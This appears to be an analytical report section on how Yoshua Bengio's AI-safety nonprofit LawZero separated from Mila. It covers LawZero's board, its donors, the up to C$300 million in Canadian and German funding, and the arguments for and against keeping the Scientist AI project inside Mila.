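Nobody has published a count of the people who moved from Mila to LawZero. LawZero had more than 15 researchers at its launch, and BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that many of its research team have connections to Mila. Affiliations on the Scientist AI papers changed from mostly Mila in 2025 to mostly LawZero in 2026, but this is only a rough guide to how many people moved, because some of the change could come from newcomers joining the project.

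The clearest formal tie between Mila and LawZero is now Pisano, Mila's chief executive, who sits on LawZero's board. LawZero (2026) announced her appointment in January, along with those of the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former Rolls-Royce chief executive John Rose and others. Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs the board, and Bengio is also a member. The board's first priorities included raising money and deciding how to obtain computing power. Mila needs both too, and often asks the same federal minister for them. Pisano could therefore help the two organisations avoid competing, but she could face a conflict of interest if Ottawa had only enough money for one of them. Directors usually deal with such conflicts by withdrawing from the decision.

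### From donors to governments

LawZero had raised about US$30 million by its launch. The donors it named were the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. In August 2025 the Gates Foundation added a grant for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms, which took the total to more than US$35 million (LawZero, 2025). LawZero did not disclose the size of the grant, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

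LawZero then turned to governments for funding. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* that Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, announced a letter of intent on 19 February 2026. Such a letter states a plan but does not normally commit money. Solomon promised that Ottawa would be a "meaningful backer" and said that LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff. Press reports at the time put its staff at about 30.

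On 16 September, at the ALL IN conference in Montréal, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero. Germany is paying half, or €100 million, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives Canada's share as C$150 million and Germany's as more than C$160 million after conversion, so the announced total is probably rounded. Neither LawZero's release nor the German report gives a payment period or the conditions for receiving the full amount.

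The German digital ministry said its money would support research and development at LawZero's new German site, and LawZero plans an office in Berlin. So perhaps only half of the C$300 million will pay for work in Canada. The day after the announcement, the ministry played down hopes of simple solutions to the dangers of AI (rbb's *Bundesdigitalministerium* (2026)).

The table compares these commitments with the main public grants to Mila.

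| Recipient | Funder and purpose | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mila | Ottawa, for work with companies and other organisations | 2021–27 | C$28 million |
| Mila | Ottawa, for a computing cluster | 2025–29 | C$19.7 million |
| Mila | Québec, for research, talent and adoption | Announced February 2026 | C$36 million |
| LawZero | Ottawa, for Scientist AI | Announced September 2026 | Up to C$150 million |
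| LawZero | Germany, for research at the German site | Announced September 2026 | Up to €100 million |

The three grants to Mila total C$83.7 million, so Ottawa alone has promised LawZero nearly twice as much. The comparison leaves out the federal research chairs held by Mila's professors and the money Pisano is negotiating for open-source work. If the two governments paid the full C$300 million over five years, LawZero would receive C$60 million a year, slightly more than Mila's income in 2024–25.

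The sum is still modest for what Bengio wants to build. If 200 employees cost an average of C$200,000 a year, they would use up C$200 million in five years, leaving C$100 million for computing and everything else. LawZero may therefore need much more money before it can train a guardrail as capable as the leading companies' agents.

### The case for separation

Besides researchers, Scientist AI needs engineers to label its training text, train its networks and write the code that connects them. Mila could not have assigned this work to its professors, because universities employ them. Doctoral students could do some of it, but they need original results to graduate, and months spent maintaining shared software rarely produce any. LawZero can hire people for these jobs and keep them on one project for years.

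Bengio needed employees, but Mila already had applied scientists and could have set up a team of them for Scientist AI. The stronger reasons for a separate organisation concern money and control. On a shared cluster, a training run that took months would compete with the needs of Mila's other professors, and managers would have to decide who waited. LawZero's board doesn't have to weigh Scientist AI against projects in medical imaging or biodiversity. Donors who care only about catastrophic risk also know that LawZero won't spend their money on other subjects.

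A separate organisation can also set its own rules on publication. Mila trains students who need to publish, and has accepted a federal task to advance open-source AI. In another advertisement, LawZero describes assessing research tools, before releasing them outside the organisation, for "dual use", meaning that a tool built for a good purpose could also serve a harmful one. Bengio proposed similar review boards for laboratories in 2023. Mila could have adopted such checks too, but it would have had to apply them to hundreds of projects or decide which to exempt.

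LawZero said it chose a nonprofit structure to be "insulated from market and government pressures, which risk compromising AI safety". Mila is also a nonprofit, so the legal form makes little difference here. More importantly, LawZero, unlike Mila, does not depend on industrial partners who want to recruit its students and use its research. If LawZero researchers find a dangerous flaw in Google's models, they have no colleagues trying to renew a partnership with Google.

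However, LawZero is not fully independent of companies. Its donors now include Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI and profits when developers build bigger models. LawZero has not said how much Nvidia gave, so it is hard to judge whether Nvidia has any influence.

Governments are a bigger concern. Canada and Germany have now promised LawZero about six times its first US$35 million (C$49 million at about C$1.40 to the US dollar). Mélanie Joly, Canada's industry minister, justified her country's share partly by good jobs and competitive industries. Solomon and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, both spoke of technological sovereignty. These aims fit Bengio's as long as Scientist AI looks promising, but they would conflict if ministers wanted a Canadian or German product on the market before his team had good evidence that it was safe.

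Funding from two governments offers some protection, because neither can dictate the whole programme. But if Germany pays only for the German site, it could still close that site by withdrawing its funding. A long contract with payments tied to research milestones, not product release dates, would protect LawZero better. A reserve of private donations would also help.

### The case for keeping the work at Mila

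Mila's researchers do not appear to have argued in public that LawZero should have stayed, but there are good reasons to think it should have. The most important is its potential influence on students, whom Open Philanthropy had hoped to interest in safety through its 2017 grant. A student who arrives to work on language models and has never thought about loss of control might switch to that subject after sharing an office with someone who studies it. The same student would be much less likely to apply to an organisation that works only on loss of control.

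LawZero can make up for part of this. Its team page lists professors from the Université de Montréal and Polytechnique Montréal as outside researchers, and they could bring students into the project. LawZero could also offer graduates an alternative to jobs at AI companies. With 200 employees, it would probably have far more such jobs than Mila's professors could have created from their grants.

The second reason is that university researchers can criticise the project more freely. Lajoie, for example, has worked with Bengio while publicly disagreeing with him about extinction. A tenured professor like him can conclude that Scientist AI will not work and lose nothing. A LawZero employee who concluded the same would be arguing against the organisation's main project, and perhaps against their own job. Even sincere researchers may find it harder to see flaws in an idea when all their colleagues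 were hired to develop it.

So far this has not stopped LawZero's researchers from admitting weaknesses, including in their own safety bound. The advertisement that mentions dual use also asks for methods documented well enough for others to verify, reproduce and audit. But outsiders cannot check the most important claims without access to the trained Predictor and enough computing power to search for errors. Mila professors who doubt the approach would be well placed to check them if LawZero let them, and their doubts would make a favourable verdict more convincing.

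Keeping the work at Mila would also have given Bengio more influence over other researchers, because a large safety group inside the institute could have supervised students jointly with professors in medicine, law or robotics. Larochelle told Hemmadi in November 2025 that Mila wanted to be "a leader in how we think about the development of AI". Mila will find it harder to lead on loss of control when the largest group working on the problem has its own management and offices.

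Bengio could have kept theory and evaluation at Mila and moved only the engineering to LawZero, which would have given him some of the benefits of both arrangements. The two organisations could still divide the work this way. Joint supervision and a fund for Mila professors to test LawZero's systems would cost very little compared with C$300 million.

### Did Mila change, or stay as it was?

Some of the evidence suggests a real change at Mila. The institute hosted LawZero while it was starting up, spent money on it and let its own chief executive join LawZero's board. Managers who thought catastrophic risk was a distraction would have had little reason to do any of this. Mila also gave up some of its best-known founder's time to the new organisation.

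But the evidence so far suggests that separation also let most of Mila stay as it was. If the two governments had given the C$300 million to Mila over five years, the institute's income would have roughly doubled, and more than half of its budget would have gone to one project on catastrophic risk. Mila would have had to reorganise its management, its computing and probably its relations with partners. Instead it kept its six priorities and appointed a director who wanted more start-ups. Mila did not turn this money down, though, and the governments might never have offered it so much.

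The board papers from 2024 and early 2025 would show whether anyone intended that. Bengio may have asked for independence from the start, in which case Mila was helping him carry out his own plan. If he wanted to stay but managers refused him the staff or processors, the spin-out would be evidence that Mila resisted change. The operating agreement would show what Mila has provided since the launch, who paid for it, and who owns the software that Bengio's team wrote at the institute.

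A list of LawZero's researchers and their previous employers would also help, if someone also checked what happened to the positions they left at Mila. If 12 came from Mila, for example, and by the end of 2027 their old research groups had recruited about as many people to study loss of control, LawZero would have added to Mila's safety research. If the groups had given those positions to people working on other subjects, the research would only have moved. The thesis topics of Bengio's remaining doctoral students would be an early sign, because he can still choose to supervise work on Scientist AI at the university.
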